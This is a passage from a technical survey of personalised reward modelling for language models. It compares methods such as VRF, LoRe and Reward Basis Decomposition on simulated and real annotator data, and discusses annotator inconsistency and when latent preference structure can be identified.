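LoRe gives a user one set of weights, whether they come from three labels or three hundred. Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, combine the weighted sum with VPL's idea of a distribution for each user. Their method, variational reward factorisation (VRF), estimates a normal distribution from each label and merges them, so that more precise estimates count for more and the merged distribution narrows as labels accumulate. Each basis reward has a normal distribution in the same space, and the user's weights depend on how close these lie:

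w_ik = exp(−d_ik² / τ) / Σ_j exp(−d_ij² / τ)

The distance d_ik compares both the centres and the widths of the two distributions, and τ controls how sharply the weights favour the nearest basis reward.

VRF also makes training predictions more cautious when the basis rewards disagree:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(m / √(1 + πv/8))

Here m is the weighted average of the basis rewards' gaps between A and B, and v is the weighted variance of those gaps. If a user weights two basis rewards equally and their gaps are +4 and −2, the average is 1, which would normally give a probability of 73%. The variance of 9 lowers this to 62%.

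This correction makes sense if the weights express doubt about which basis reward applies to the user, but less so if the user really is an even blend, because such a person may be quite sure how to trade one consideration against another. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples from PRISM, a user whose ten labels involved five basis rewards came out as more uncertain than one whose ten labels centred on two, though the first user may just have broader tastes.

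### Results on simulated and real annotators

The table compares the accuracy of a single reward function with that of a personalised model on choices left out of training. In the first six rows, researchers built the differences between users into the data. The last three rows use real people's choices. TL;DR is a dataset in which paid workers chose the better of two summaries of a Reddit post.

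| Users and data | One reward function | Personalised | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two simulated users who rank pets differently | 63.3% | 100% (VPL) | Poddar and colleagues |
| Two simulated types, one favouring helpfulness and one honesty | 49.8% | 74.8% (VPL) | Poddar and colleagues |
| Four simulated types, each with its own criterion | 53.5% | 61.5% (VPL) | Poddar and colleagues |
| TL;DR relabelled by length, for two opposed groups | 58.9% | 92.8% (PAL) | Chen and colleagues |
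| Images with colour filters, for a red and a blue group | 75.4% | 95.2% (PAL) | Chen and colleagues |
| Simulated users based on ten reward models | 90.4% | 95.3% (VRF) | Lee and colleagues |
| Real TL;DR workers | 59.3% | 59.7% (PAL, K = 5) | Chen and colleagues |
| Real TL;DR workers | 60.9% | 62.9% (VRF) | Lee and colleagues |
| Real PRISM participants | 60.1% | 61.8% (VRF) | Lee and colleagues |

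The gains are between 5 and 37 percentage points for simulated users and at most 2 for real ones. Bose and colleagues reported a much larger gain for LoRe on PRISM, from 62.5% to 71.0%, but a bug in the data preparation had affected LoRe's reported accuracies, and Eldagla and colleagues could not reproduce them. When Lee and colleagues ran LoRe on PRISM, its accuracy was 60.0%, no better than a single reward function.

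The simulations show that these methods can find differences between users when the differences are large. They are not evidence that people vary continuously, because most of the simulated populations consist of types. In the sixth row, for example, each simulated user is a random blend of ten reward models, and a parameter α controls how even the blends are. In the setting shown, α is 0.001, so a user's largest weight averages more than 99% and the population is effectively ten latent classes. Even at α = 0.1, which Bose and colleagues call "near uniform", the largest weight averages more than half.

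Barreto and colleagues' simulated users also fall into discrete types, but far more of them. Each user either likes or dislikes each of 13 features of a text, such as its length or its number of adverbs, which allows 8,192 combinations. With ten labels from each of 500 new users, a model with 32 learned features predicted about 70% of their choices. A latent class model might need thousands of classes for this population, so a weighted sum of features can be the better tool even when everyone belongs to a discrete type. The researchers also ran a test closer to real preferences, using existing reward models as the users. Those models learned from human labels, but each reflects an average over many people.

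PReF's main results come from simulations too. In one dataset, a language model played 84 users, each with two traits such as a liking for concise answers. In the other, a language model added labels to PRISM, because PRISM lacks prompts that several people judged. Shenfeld and colleagues then recruited 28 volunteers, who each made 30 choices between two responses. The first 15 choices set the volunteer's weights. In the other 15, the volunteer compared a standard GPT-4o response with one adapted to those weights. Volunteers preferred the adapted response 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). This is encouraging, but they did not compare their adapted responses with ones adapted to somebody else, so some of the advantage may come from changes that nearly everyone would have liked.

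Chen and colleagues attribute the small gains on real data partly to how developers collect it. Developers give annotators detailed instructions about what to value, so the labels reflect those instructions more than the annotators' own tastes. In a large dataset of image preferences, different people who judged the same pair agreed 94% of the time. The explanation fits PRISM less well, since its participants wrote their own requests, but PRISM has few labels per person.

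One of Lee and colleagues' results counts against a single bell curve as the distribution of users, but it leaves open other forms of continuous variation. VRF normally assumes that users come from a mixture of K bell curves, one around each basis reward. With a single standard bell curve instead, its accuracy fell from 62.9% to 61.1% on TL;DR and from 61.8% to 60.2% on PRISM, which removed almost all of its advantage over a single reward function. Several overlapping bell curves can also approximate a smooth, lopsided distribution, so the mixture's higher accuracy doesn't show that users form groups. The differences are also small, and on TL;DR VRF's accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.1 points between runs.

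### Few dimensions and smooth variation

Reward gaps can be arranged in a table with a row for each annotator and a column for each pair of responses. LoRe and PReF assume that this table has low rank, meaning that every row is a weighted sum of the same few rows. In a test with 40 labels per simulated user, PReF gained little from having more than six basis rewards. If real people behaved like the simulated users, this result would suggest that their preferences vary along about six dimensions. It would not show how people are distributed along those dimensions.

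Discrete groups would also produce a low-rank table. If every other pair in the necklace example also compared a long response with a short one, each annotator's row would be a multiple of a single pattern, whether the annotators formed two camps or an even spread. The table would have rank one in both cases. More generally, K latent classes give a table of rank at most K, because each row is a copy of one of K rows.

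Annotators' weights would cluster if they formed discrete groups and spread out if they varied continuously. Seeing the difference takes many labels per person. Suppose two equal camps have weights of +0.5 and −0.5 on a basis reward, and everyone labels 15 pairs whose responses differ by 1 on it. The standard error of each person's estimated weight is about 0.53, so the estimates form a single hump. With 60 labels each, the error halves and two humps appear. The typical annotator made far fewer than 60 comparisons in PRISM and only slightly more than 60 in Community Alignment, and only some of those would have depended on any one consideration.

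## The case that stable differences are small in current data

Latent classes and weighted sums both assume that annotators differ in stable ways that a model can learn. Their small gains on real annotators give some reason to doubt this. Perhaps people contradict themselves so often that little of their disagreement would recur if they judged the same responses again, or perhaps they mostly want the same things from a chatbot. In either case, a developer who sorts annotators into groups or places them on a scale is largely modelling noise.

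### Measuring persistent disagreement

Suppose annotator i chooses response A over response B with probability p_i each time they see the pair. If a choice of A scores +1 and a choice of B scores −1, the annotator's average score is m_i = 2p_i − 1. Saravanan and colleagues define persistent disagreement, τ, as the variance of m_i across annotators. τ is 0 if everyone has the same probability of choosing A, and 1 if half always choose A and the other half always choose B.

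Nobody can observe p_i directly, but two rates of disagreement are enough to calculate τ. If an annotator labels the pair twice, and the answers are independent given p_i, they differ with probability

2p_i(1 − p_i) = (1 − m_i²) / 2

The average of this over all annotators is the disagreement within a person:

D_within = (1 − E[m²]) / 2

For two annotators drawn at random, only the population's average score, μ, matters:

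D_between = (1 − μ²) / 2

A variance is the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean, so subtracting gives

D_between − D_within = (E[m²] − μ²) / 2 = τ / 2

For example, two annotators might disagree about a pair 40% of the time, while one annotator who labels it twice gives different answers 25% of the time. The difference, 0.40 − 0.25 = 0.15, is half of τ, so τ is 0.30. Three eighths of the disagreement (0.15 out of 0.40) is persistent, and the rest comes from annotators being inconsistent with themselves. We can't tell from these rates alone whether people form two groups or a smooth spread. In the necklace example, τ is 0.93 for the two firm camps, 0.52 for the even spread and 0 for the indifferent annotators.

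The calculation fails if the two answers aren't independent. People who remember their first answer may repeat it, which makes τ too large. A longer gap between the answers avoids this but gives tastes time to change. Saravanan and colleagues also point out that τ includes every lasting difference between annotators, such as a habit of reading the instructions in a particular way, so a high τ doesn't necessarily mean that people hold different values. τ can't be calculated from anonymous labels because they don't show who answered twice.

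Few datasets measure both how often people change their own answers and how often they disagree with each other. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people changed their answers 32% of the time, but each person judged responses only to their own questions, so disagreement between people could not be measured. Slight preferences were so unstable that the researchers built their reward model only on strong ones.

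### How often annotators contradict themselves

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many labels don't express a preference. They draw on decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion on, or made up an opinion on the spot. They looked for the same behaviour in AI data by searching PRISM and a second dataset, PluriHarms, for cases where one annotator had rated very similar items. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various requests to a chatbot were, from 0 to 100. The researchers counted two ratings as inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points.

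In PRISM, 136 of 683 similar pairs were inconsistent. Only 65 of those 136 had identical responses, and a person can reasonably score different responses differently. The researchers read the 44 cases in which the request, response and language model were all the same. One annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers attributed 25 of the 44 cases to annotators having no real preference and 14 to preferences made up on the spot.

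These cases show that large contradictions happen, but not how often, because the researchers left out identical items that received similar scores. Some of the repeated ratings may not have been made on separate occasions. After the opening turn, PRISM showed two replies from the same model together, and an annotator who had to pick between identical replies might have moved one slider arbitrarily.

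PluriHarms includes three pairs of requests that the researchers judged to have the same meaning in different words. An annotator's ratings of the two versions were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. Gaps that large occurred 5% of the time for a pair about the education of bank executives and 24% of the time for a pair about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems. The average rating of the reactor requests also differed by 15 points between the two wordings, so some annotators may have seen a real difference that the researchers did not.

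Ghafouri and colleagues also calculated an inconsistency ratio for each PluriHarms annotator. They sorted the requests into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and divided the variance of a person's ratings within a theme by the variance expected from the same number of that person's ratings drawn at random. A ratio near 1 means that the person's ratings vary about as much within a theme as across all requests.

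Most annotators had ratios below 1, and the ratios varied continuously, with no separate cluster of bad annotators. Age, education, politics and personality explained almost none of the variation. If this is right, a developer can't remove the noise by screening out a few careless people. But the ratio is a poor substitute for asking the same question twice. A theme can contain both mild and severe requests, and an annotator who carefully distinguishes them gets a higher ratio.

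Annotators with below-average ratios also rated requests 13 points more harmful than the others did. Careless answers could produce this pattern, since mistakes about a request that deserves 100 can only lower its rating. A stable difference in strictness between people could also produce it, but would matter little when they compare two responses, because strictness lowers the scores of both.

### Reward Basis Decomposition

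If annotators have stable tastes, knowing who is choosing should make a choice easier to predict. Eldagla and colleagues tested this in November 2026 with a method called Reward Basis Decomposition (RBD). It starts from a weighted sum of basis rewards, as in LoRe, and splits each weight in two:

r_i(x, y) = Σ_k (w̄_k + δ_ik) × φ_k(x, y)

The population term w̄_k is the weight that all annotators share, and the personal term δ_ik is annotator i's departure from it. Fitting maximises the probability of the labels, with one penalty on the size of the shared reward and another on the size of the personal departures. The second penalty makes the model less likely to fit random variation in the labels as personal preference. Setting every δ_ik to zero after fitting leaves a single reward function for everyone, and any resulting loss of accuracy is the personal terms' contribution.

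Unlike LoRe, RBD allows negative weights. With a single basis reward v, RBD can represent two annotators with opposite preferences by giving one a weight of 0.4 and the other −0.4. LoRe would give both the same reward function unless it had −v as a second basis reward. Weights of 0.7 on v and 0.3 on −v would then give 0.4v, and swapping them would give −0.4v. On simulated annotators with opposing tastes, RBD reached 89.0% accuracy with one basis reward. LoRe was at chance with one and reached 88.8% with two.

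Eldagla and colleagues fitted RBD to 200 English-speaking annotators from Community Alignment, who had a median of 225 pairs each, and to 1,029 PRISM participants, who had a median of 15 test pairs each. One choice among four responses can yield three pairs. The basis rewards had the same form as LoRe's and were built on 4,096 numbers from Skywork, an existing reward model.

On Community Alignment, Skywork's own reward predicted 64.0% of the test choices and RBD predicted about 67.0%. Setting the personal terms to zero changed RBD's accuracy by 0.07 percentage points, less than the variation between runs. The result was similar without the penalty on personal terms, and for the 37 annotators with at least 250 pairs. On PRISM, the shared reward raised accuracy from 59.0% to 63.3%, but an annotator's own fitted reward predicted their choices no better than another annotator's did.

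The shared part, by contrast, carried over well from one set of people to another. The researchers split 941 Community Alignment annotators into two halves and fitted a shared reward to each. The first half's shared reward predicted 67.0% of the second half's choices, while the second half's own shared reward predicted 67.2%.

They also tested the case personalisation is meant for, where a new user provides a few labels. They fitted the basis rewards and population weights on 140 annotators, froze them, and learned only the personal terms for the other 60.

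| Labelled pairs per new user | Population weights only | With personal terms |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% |

Personal terms never helped. With few labels they probably fitted noise, although the differences are close to the variation between runs.

### The trouble with LoRe's results

A formatting bug, which LoRe's authors confirmed privately, inflated its published accuracies. Eldagla and colleagues found that the released code stored the chosen response as plain text and the rejected one as a list, which added brackets and quotation marks to the rejected response. The model could therefore identify the chosen response by punctuation. With both responses in the same format, LoRe's accuracy fell from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the existing reward model.

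On Community Alignment, the corrected LoRe predicted 99.5% of the choices it was trained on but only 61% of new ones, while RBD predicted 72.5% and 67%. LoRe was flexible enough to memorise its training labels, so its personal weights are poor evidence of what people like.

### Planted preferences

RBD might find no personal preferences because it can't detect them. To check, Eldagla and colleagues simulated 60 annotators who liked some qualities of a response and disliked others, and had them all judge the same responses. A single shared reward predicted 52% of their choices, while rewards fitted to each annotator predicted 91%. The method was less good at telling the annotators apart, matching only about half of them to their own true preferences rather than another annotator's.

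The researchers also planted a preference in the real PRISM data. They picked a direction in the space of 4,096 numbers, removed any existing preference along it, and had two groups of annotators favour opposite ends. With 15 pairs per person, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%, so 15 pairs can be enough to reveal a strong personal preference. This one was very strong, since the planted signal was half as large as the typical difference between two responses. They tested only two other strengths, zero and eight times this one, so the experiment doesn't show whether RBD would have detected a weak preference.

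Accuracy is also an insensitive measure, because a personal term affects it only by reversing a prediction. Suppose the population's reward gap between two responses is 1 in favor of the first, and two annotators have personal terms of +0.5 and −0.5. They choose the first response 82% and 62% of the time, which is a stable difference. But the best prediction for both is the first response, so their personal terms add nothing to accuracy. A more sensitive test would compare the probabilities that the model gives to new labels with and without personal terms.

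### PRISM participants two years later

A different personalization method also gave only a small benefit when tested on real people. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 PRISM participants from 52 countries after two years. The researchers had trained one chatbot on all participants' pooled PRISM labels and another that adapted to each participant. The second used ten learned vectors for each person, placed before the request in the language model's input, so a person's tastes could affect its answers in more complicated ways than in a weighted sum. Without knowing which was which, participants compared both chatbots with the original and with one that was given a written description of the participant.

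After seeing one response from each chatbot, participants chose the personalised one 31.8% of the time, the pooled one 28.5%, the original 22.0% and the one with the description 17.7%. After whole conversations, they rated the personalised chatbot 5.8 points higher than the original on a 100-point scale, and the pooled one 4.3 points higher. About three quarters of the improvement therefore came without any personalisation. The 1.5-point difference between the personalised and pooled chatbots was statistically significant.

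The participants weren't very consistent even within a session. They rated and ranked the same four conversations, and the two methods produced the same favourite 69% of the time. But their broad views of how AI should behave seem to have lasted. When shown what they had written on the subject in 2023, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences.

Kirk and colleagues suggest that the pooled chatbot may already have been partly personalized. If people who ask about religion tend to like one style and people who ask about computers another, a chatbot can learn to match its style to the subject without knowing who is asking. A small gain from personal terms would then mean that much of a person's taste can already be predicted from their requests, not that everyone has the same taste.

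### Signs of individual taste

*PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found clearer evidence of individual differences by giving a language model examples of a person's past judgements. Its 32 trained annotators compared pairs of responses for helpfulness, harmlessness or both, choosing one response or "neutral". Each annotator made 100 judgements per task. The model saw one to eight of these, sometimes with the annotator's spoken reasons or a log of their clicks, and predicted 60 others.

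The model predicted an annotator's judgements better from that annotator's own examples than from another person's, by 2.8 percentage points for harmlessness (47.7% against 45.0%, with the difference calculated before rounding) and 4.4 for helpfulness (51.5% against 47.1%). The researchers balanced the examples between neutral and other judgements as far as they could, so the model probably learned more than how often a person says "neutral". Adding spoken reasons improved the predictions, which suggests that labels alone leave out some of what makes an annotator distinctive. Adding click logs made the predictions worse.

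He and colleagues acknowledge that the signal is real but modest. When an annotator disagreed with the majority, the model predicted their label correctly about 36% of the time. Predicting the majority label would always fail in these cases, but guessing at random among the three labels would succeed 33% of the time. The model also did not reliably beat always predicting the annotator's most frequent label.

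The most stable trait in the study was how often an annotator chose "neutral", which is a habit of answering rather than a preference for certain responses. Among the ten annotators who did both tasks, the rate of choosing "neutral" in one had a correlation of 0.73 with the rate in the other. The study had no delayed retest, so it can't show how much of an annotator's behaviour would persist weeks later.

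Weak individual patterns can become clear with many labels. In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) studied four annotators who judged whether one sentence followed from another and explained their answers. A classifier identified the annotator 57% of the time from a single answer and explanation, compared with 25% by chance, and 96% of the time from the average of 50. The classifier probably relied partly on writing style, since some annotators wrote longer explanations or used more words like "might". Annotators can therefore be easy to identify even if they want the same things from a chatbot.

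RBD could also have missed tastes that its inputs don't represent well. Those inputs came from one reward model, which was trained to give everyone the same scores, so there was little pressure to preserve information about qualities that only some people care about. Better predictions seem possible. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people gave the same answer twice 68% of the time, as would be expected if they picked their favoured response 80% of the time. If Community Alignment's annotators were as consistent, a perfect model could reach about 80% accuracy, compared with RBD's 67%. This comparison is rough because the tasks differ, and the missing information could concern tastes that everyone shares.

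Annotators may also have different tastes that the available responses don't reveal. Chatbots often give similar answers, and someone who prefers bluntness can't show it when all the options are polite. This explanation fits Community Alignment less well, because personal terms didn't help there even though the opening responses contrasted. But RBD's accuracy also covers later turns, so averaging could have hidden a small gain on the opening responses.

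## Whether choice data can reveal the structure

Annotators may disagree because they fall into discrete groups, because their preferences vary continuously, or because they are indifferent, but these explanations can predict exactly the same labels. When they do, collecting more labels of the same kind won't help a developer choose between them. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data of a given type would determine it uniquely. Whether the structure of disagreement is identifiable depends on how many options annotators choose from, whether they can decline to choose, and whether the dataset records who gave each answer.

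### Opposite preferences cancel out

Chidambaram and colleagues prove the simplest case. The weighted-sum reward can be written as β·ψ(x, y), where ψ(x, y) lists a response's features, such as its brevity and warmth, and β lists an annotator's weights. The annotator picks response A over response B with probability σ(β·d), where d is A's features minus B's.

Now give half the annotators the weights β and the other half the exact opposite, −β. The share who pick A is

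½ σ(β·d) + ½ σ(−β·d) = ½

because σ(t) + σ(−t) = 1 for any t. The result doesn't depend on β or d, so every pair splits 50–50, however strong the preferences are. If everyone is indifferent, β is zero and every pair also splits 50–50. No number of anonymous labels can distinguish the two populations, even if every label is about a new pair.

The same cancellation occurs whenever each taste is exactly as common as its opposite, as in a bell curve centred on zero, so anonymous labels can't separate groups from continuous variation either. Even when the splits aren't 50–50, we could replace some of the indifferent annotators in any population with the same number of people, split evenly between two opposite tastes, and no percentage would change. This particular ambiguity disappears only if the researcher knows that nobody holds the opposite taste, which may be a reasonable assumption for accuracy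 but not for length.

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) explains that pairwise comparison data encode only the overall probability of preferring one response to another. Different populations with the same probabilities therefore look identical in the data.

### How much one percentage leaves open

Saravanan and colleagues work out how different those populations can be for a single pair. In their model, an annotator may have no preference and toss a fair coin because the interface requires a choice. As before, μ is the average score, from −1 to +1, and τ is persistent disagreement. Let α be the share of answers that would have been "no preference" if the interface had allowed it. Anonymous labels determine μ, and α and τ can then take any non-negative values that satisfy

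α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ²

Suppose 70% of labels favour A, so μ is 0.4. This could happen if 70% of annotators always choose A and 30% always choose B, which makes τ 0.84, the largest value possible for this μ. It could also happen if every annotator has the same 70% chance of choosing A, which makes τ zero. Or 40% could always choose A while the other 60% have no preference and choose each option half the time, which makes α 0.6 and τ 0.24.

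A "no preference" button reveals α but not τ, because people who choose a side might choose the other one if asked again. Asking the same people twice reveals τ but not α, so a developer who wants both needs both kinds of data.

Saravanan and colleagues illustrated this with simulated pairs that called for one of three actions: averaging out noise, personalising, or asking annotators for more information. With 512 anonymous labels per pair, a decision rule did little better than chance. Repeated labels helped it identify the pairs that called for personalising, and a "no preference" option helped it identify those that called for more information. The rule needed both to be reliable for all three actions.

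It is optimistic to assume that people without a preference choose as if by flipping a fair coin. If they tend to pick whichever response comes first, even μ no longer measures what annotators prefer.

### What a third option adds

Choosing the best of three responses can reveal structure that choosing between two does not. If the question about necklaces has a long, a medium and a short answer, an annotator with taste b gives them rewards of b, 0 and −b. The annotator picks each answer with a probability proportional to the exponential of its reward, which extends the Bradley–Terry formula to three options. The table shows how often each of five populations would pick the medium answer. In the last column, the lengths are twice as far apart, so the rewards are 2b, 0 and −2b.

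| Population | Any pair | Medium, out of three | Medium, with lengths further apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone indifferent | 50% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Two firm camps, b = ±4 | 50% | 1.8% | 0.0% |
| Even spread from −4 to +4 | 50% | 14.7% | 7.6% |
| Two milder camps, b = ±1.73 | 50% | 14.7% | 3.0% |
| 20% indifferent, 40% at each of b = ±2.17 | 50% | 14.7% | 7.6% |

In pairwise comparisons, the medium answer ties with the long one because people who prefer brevity vote for it, and with the short one because people who prefer detail do. When all three are available, each group has an answer it prefers to the medium one. A bad response would lose the pairwise comparisons too.

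Economists call this model, with tastes that vary across people, the random-coefficients logit or mixed logit. Fox, Kim and colleagues (2011), in *The random coefficients logit model is identified*, proved that choices of this kind determine the whole distribution of β, whatever its shape. One choice per person is enough, and nobody needs to know who made it. In the version that Chidambaram and colleagues restate for chatbots, there are four conditions:

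- Each choice has at least three options.
- The features of the responses vary continuously in a region around zero.
- An annotator's tastes are unrelated to the responses they see.
- Extreme tastes are rare enough for the distribution's moments (its mean, variance and so on) to determine its shape.

The theorem also assumes that the logistic formula is correct and that the researcher knows which features matter. PRISM probably violates the third condition, just as it violates the similar assumption behind EM-DPO.

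The second condition is very demanding, as the last three rows of the table show. With one set of lengths, the even spread looks the same as two mild camps. Adding a second set rules out those camps, but three groups then match the even spread in both columns. A third set would rule out those three groups, but some larger number would match again. For any finite list of questions, a population with finitely many types can give exactly the same percentages as a smooth one. Fox and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming an endless variety of options. With real data, the claim that annotators form groups can be tested only if it limits the number of groups.

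Developers can also discard the information that the third option adds if they split each choice into pairs in which the winner beats each loser. If the two firm camps' choices from three answers were split this way, the medium answer would lose 96% of its comparisons, although it would tie in a real pairwise vote.

### Which tastes go together

Another way to describe a population is by the correlations between people's preferences for different responses. If people who like one response tend to dislike another, a person's opinion of one helps predict their opinion of the other, and any personalised model relies on such predictions. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2026) studies whether choices reveal these correlations. It uses the correlated probit model, in which each person's rewards for a fixed list of items come from a joint normal distribution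 and the person picks the item with the highest reward.

With three or more items, infinitely many combinations of averages and correlations provably produce the same pairwise percentages. This is plausible because three items give only three pairwise percentages, while the model has four unknowns. The gaps between the average rewards contribute two unknowns and the spread and correlation of those gaps contribute three, but one drops out because the scale of the rewards is arbitrary.

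Asking annotators to pick the best of three options, A, B and C, removes the ambiguity. Everyone who prefers B to C either likes B best or ranks A first, B second and C third. The share with that full ranking is therefore the share who prefer B to C minus the share who pick B from the three. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that the shares of all such rankings determine every average and correlation, up to the arbitrary scale.

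They then tested how well a model could predict a person's choice between two items from that person's ranking of four others. On simulated people with strong correlations and no item more popular on average, a model trained on best-of-three choices was right 79% of the time, compared with 50% for one trained on pairs. The gain was much smaller for real people. In a survey where everyone ranked the same kinds of sushi, the best-of-three model scored 68%, the pairwise model 65%, and a plain logit, which ignores individual differences, 66%. On two large datasets of film ratings, the best-of-three model beat the pairwise one but not the plain logit. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues attribute this to strong average effects, where some items are more popular with nearly everyone. Similarly, in Community Alignment, a shared reward predicted choices as well as personal rewards did.

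Correlations can still affect what to offer people. Under the plain logit, the best menu of two kinds of sushi was two popular kinds of tuna. The best-of-three model replaced one of them with sea urchin, which divides people and appeals to those who care less for tuna. Its menus of two or three gave more people their favourite than the plain logit's did.

This model can't show whether people form groups, because it assumes a normal distribution. Two opposed camps would appear as a strong negative correlation. The model also requires each pair of items to appear together many times, so the amount of data required grows with the square of the number of items. Chatbot responses are mostly unique, so a developer would have to describe them by shared features instead.

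### When the number of classes is known

Anonymous pairs can reveal a lot about the classes if a researcher assumes there are exactly two. *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proved that a mixture of two Bradley–Terry classes is generically identifiable if there are at least five items. Five items give ten pairwise percentages, and the model has nine unknowns: four reward gaps for each class and the share of one class. Four items would give only six percentages for seven unknowns.

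"Generically" means that the theorem has exceptions, but parameters drawn at random from a smooth distribution have zero probability of being one. Two equal camps with opposite tastes are such an exception. If the camps are slightly unequal, or not quite opposite, the theorem may apply, but every percentage is so close to 50% that a researcher would need an enormous number of labels to use it.

The theorem doesn't provide evidence for two classes either, because it assumes them. Three classes would have 14 unknowns, which ten percentages couldn't determine. Chatbot data also rarely contain five responses to the same request.

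Complete rankings contain more information than pairwise choices, but they can also be insufficient to identify the classes. *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* (Zhao, Piech and Xia, 2016) proves that, under the standard extension of the Bradley–Terry model to rankings, k classes are not identifiable in general from rankings of 2k − 1 or fewer options. An earlier analysis of an Irish election had fitted four classes to voters' rankings of five candidates and interpreted them as voting blocs, but by this theorem four classes require at least eight candidates. Zhao and colleagues did not find a second set of blocs that fits equally well, but they point out that one may exist, and that the published blocs could then be very different from the real ones.

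Choices among three items don't always reveal the structure either, if the items are fixed. Oh and Shah (2014), in *Learning Mixed Multinomial Logit Model from Ordinal Data*, give two different mixtures that produce the same results for every comparison of three items. For mixtures of two classes, Tang (2020), in *Learning an arbitrary mixture of two multinomial logits*, shows that such failures are negligibly rare. These results are consistent with those of Fox and colleagues, who assume that the researcher can keep changing the features of the options.

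### Linking labels to people

Labels are more informative when they can be traced to individual annotators. Suppose half of all annotators choose the long response in each of two pairs. If the same people chose it both times, the annotators differ in a lasting way, and if the two choices are unrelated, there is no sign that they do. Oh and Shah's method uses this information but still assumes that annotators fall into classes. It takes several comparisons from each person, works out each class's choice probabilities from the way answers occur together, and then finds the rewards that explain those probabilities.

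With enough labels per person, a researcher can drop that assumption and estimate each person's weights directly. If an annotator picks A with probability p, then

β·d = log(p / (1 − p))

Each pair gives one such equation, so two suitable pairs are enough to find an annotator's weights on two features. Suppose response A scores one point higher than B on brevity and the same on everything else, and the annotator picks A 73% of the time. The weight on brevity is then 1. If C differs from D only in being warmer, and the same annotator picks C half the time, the weight on warmth is zero. After finding every annotator's weights, the researcher can plot them and look for gaps.

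The difficulty is that the number of different pairs each person must label grows with the number of features, as Chidambaram and colleagues note. A model that describes responses by 4,096 numbers, as LoRe's does, would need 4,096 suitable pairs from each annotator, who would have to label each one repeatedly because a single label doesn't reveal p. The typical annotator in Community Alignment made far fewer comparisons. Researchers need far fewer if they assume that only a handful of features matter, or that annotators resemble one another, but their conclusions then depend on those assumptions. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) points out that repeated comparisons may be hard to get from any one user, even on a platform with a huge number of comparisons.

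### Why fitted types are not evidence of types

Lindsay's theorem still applies when labels are linked. If a researcher lets the distribution of tastes take any shape, the best-fitting distribution (the nonparametric maximum-likelihood estimate) consists of separate types even when people vary smoothly.

If a dataset contains N different strings of answers, some population with at most N types fits it at least as well as any smooth distribution of tastes. For any one taste β, we can calculate the probability of each string and treat the N probabilities as the coordinates of a point. A population with several tastes corresponds to a weighted average of such points. Making any of the N strings more probable improves the fit, so the best-fitting population lies on the outer surface of the set of all possible averages. Any point on that surface is a weighted average of at most N of the original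 points, each of which represents one type.

The estimate is "known to be a discrete distribution function", according to R-universe's *Package 'nspmix'*, the manual for one program that computes it.

Some economists use types only to approximate a continuous distribution. *Linear Regression Estimation of Discrete Choice Models with Nonparametric Distributions* (Bajari, Fox and Ryan, 2007) starts from a fixed number of types. The overall choice probabilities are then the sum of the types' probabilities, weighted by each type's share, so constrained linear regression can estimate the shares.

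Even when the classes are real and the model is correct, the data may be too noisy to reveal them. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reports a test that recovered a known mixture of Bradley–Terry classes from simulated data in most settings, but failed when there were many classes with highly correlated rewards, or when noise dominated. Both conditions are plausible for chatbot annotators, who seem to agree about much of what makes a response good and often contradict themselves. Best-of-three choices don't guarantee success either, since a third phrase helped only a little in Chidambaram and colleagues' simulation with opposite personalities.

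### Latent classes against mixed logit

For decades, economists have compared latent classes with continuous distributions of tastes, usually by testing a latent class logit against a mixed logit with normally distributed weights.

Greene and Hensher did so with drivers in New Zealand who chose between three types of road for a long journey. The latent class model had stronger statistical support, but Greene and Hensher did not consider either model better overall. The models also gave different estimates of, for example, how much drivers would pay to save time. The stronger support for the latent class model might mean that drivers come in types, or only that their tastes don't follow a bell curve. A few classes could fit better than a single bell curve if the distribution of tastes is lopsided or has many people at zero.

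Andrews, Ainslie and Currim ran a larger comparison in 2002, using simulated household purchases so that they knew the true tastes. The continuous models fitted the existing purchases better, but the two approaches recovered each household's tastes and predicted new purchases about equally well. The exception was when there were few purchases per household, in which case the continuous models did very badly.

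The better fit of the continuous models is consistent with Lindsay's theorem, because analysts normally stop at a handful of classes, which can fit worse than a bell curve. With few purchases per household, a latent class model can predict better even if households vary continuously, because it only requires estimating which of a few profiles each household resembles, while a continuous model requires estimating each household's position on several scales. The continuous models' failure with few purchases therefore doesn't suggest that households come in types.

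The number of labels per person could therefore also determine whether latent classes or a continuous model fits chatbot data better. With as few comparisons per person as in PRISM, latent classes might fit better even if the population varies continuously. A fair test needs many more answers from each person, which psychologists have long collected with questionnaires.

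## How psychometrics tests for categories and what it has found

Each person who takes a personality questionnaire answers dozens of related questions, which gives psychologists the linked answers that most preference datasets lack. Since the 1960s, psychologists have developed ways to test whether depressed people, for example, differ from everyone else in kind or only in degree. Many of the categories they found early on now look spurious, so anyone looking for types of annotator can learn from their experience.

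### Why correlations cannot decide

Suppose annotators rate several responses, and each rating depends partly on a taste for brevity, θ:

x_j = λ_j θ + e_j

Here x_j is the rating of response j, λ_j measures how strongly that rating depends on the taste, and e_j is random error. The covariance between the ratings of responses j and k is λ_j × λ_k × Var(θ), so it depends on the distribution of the taste only through its variance.

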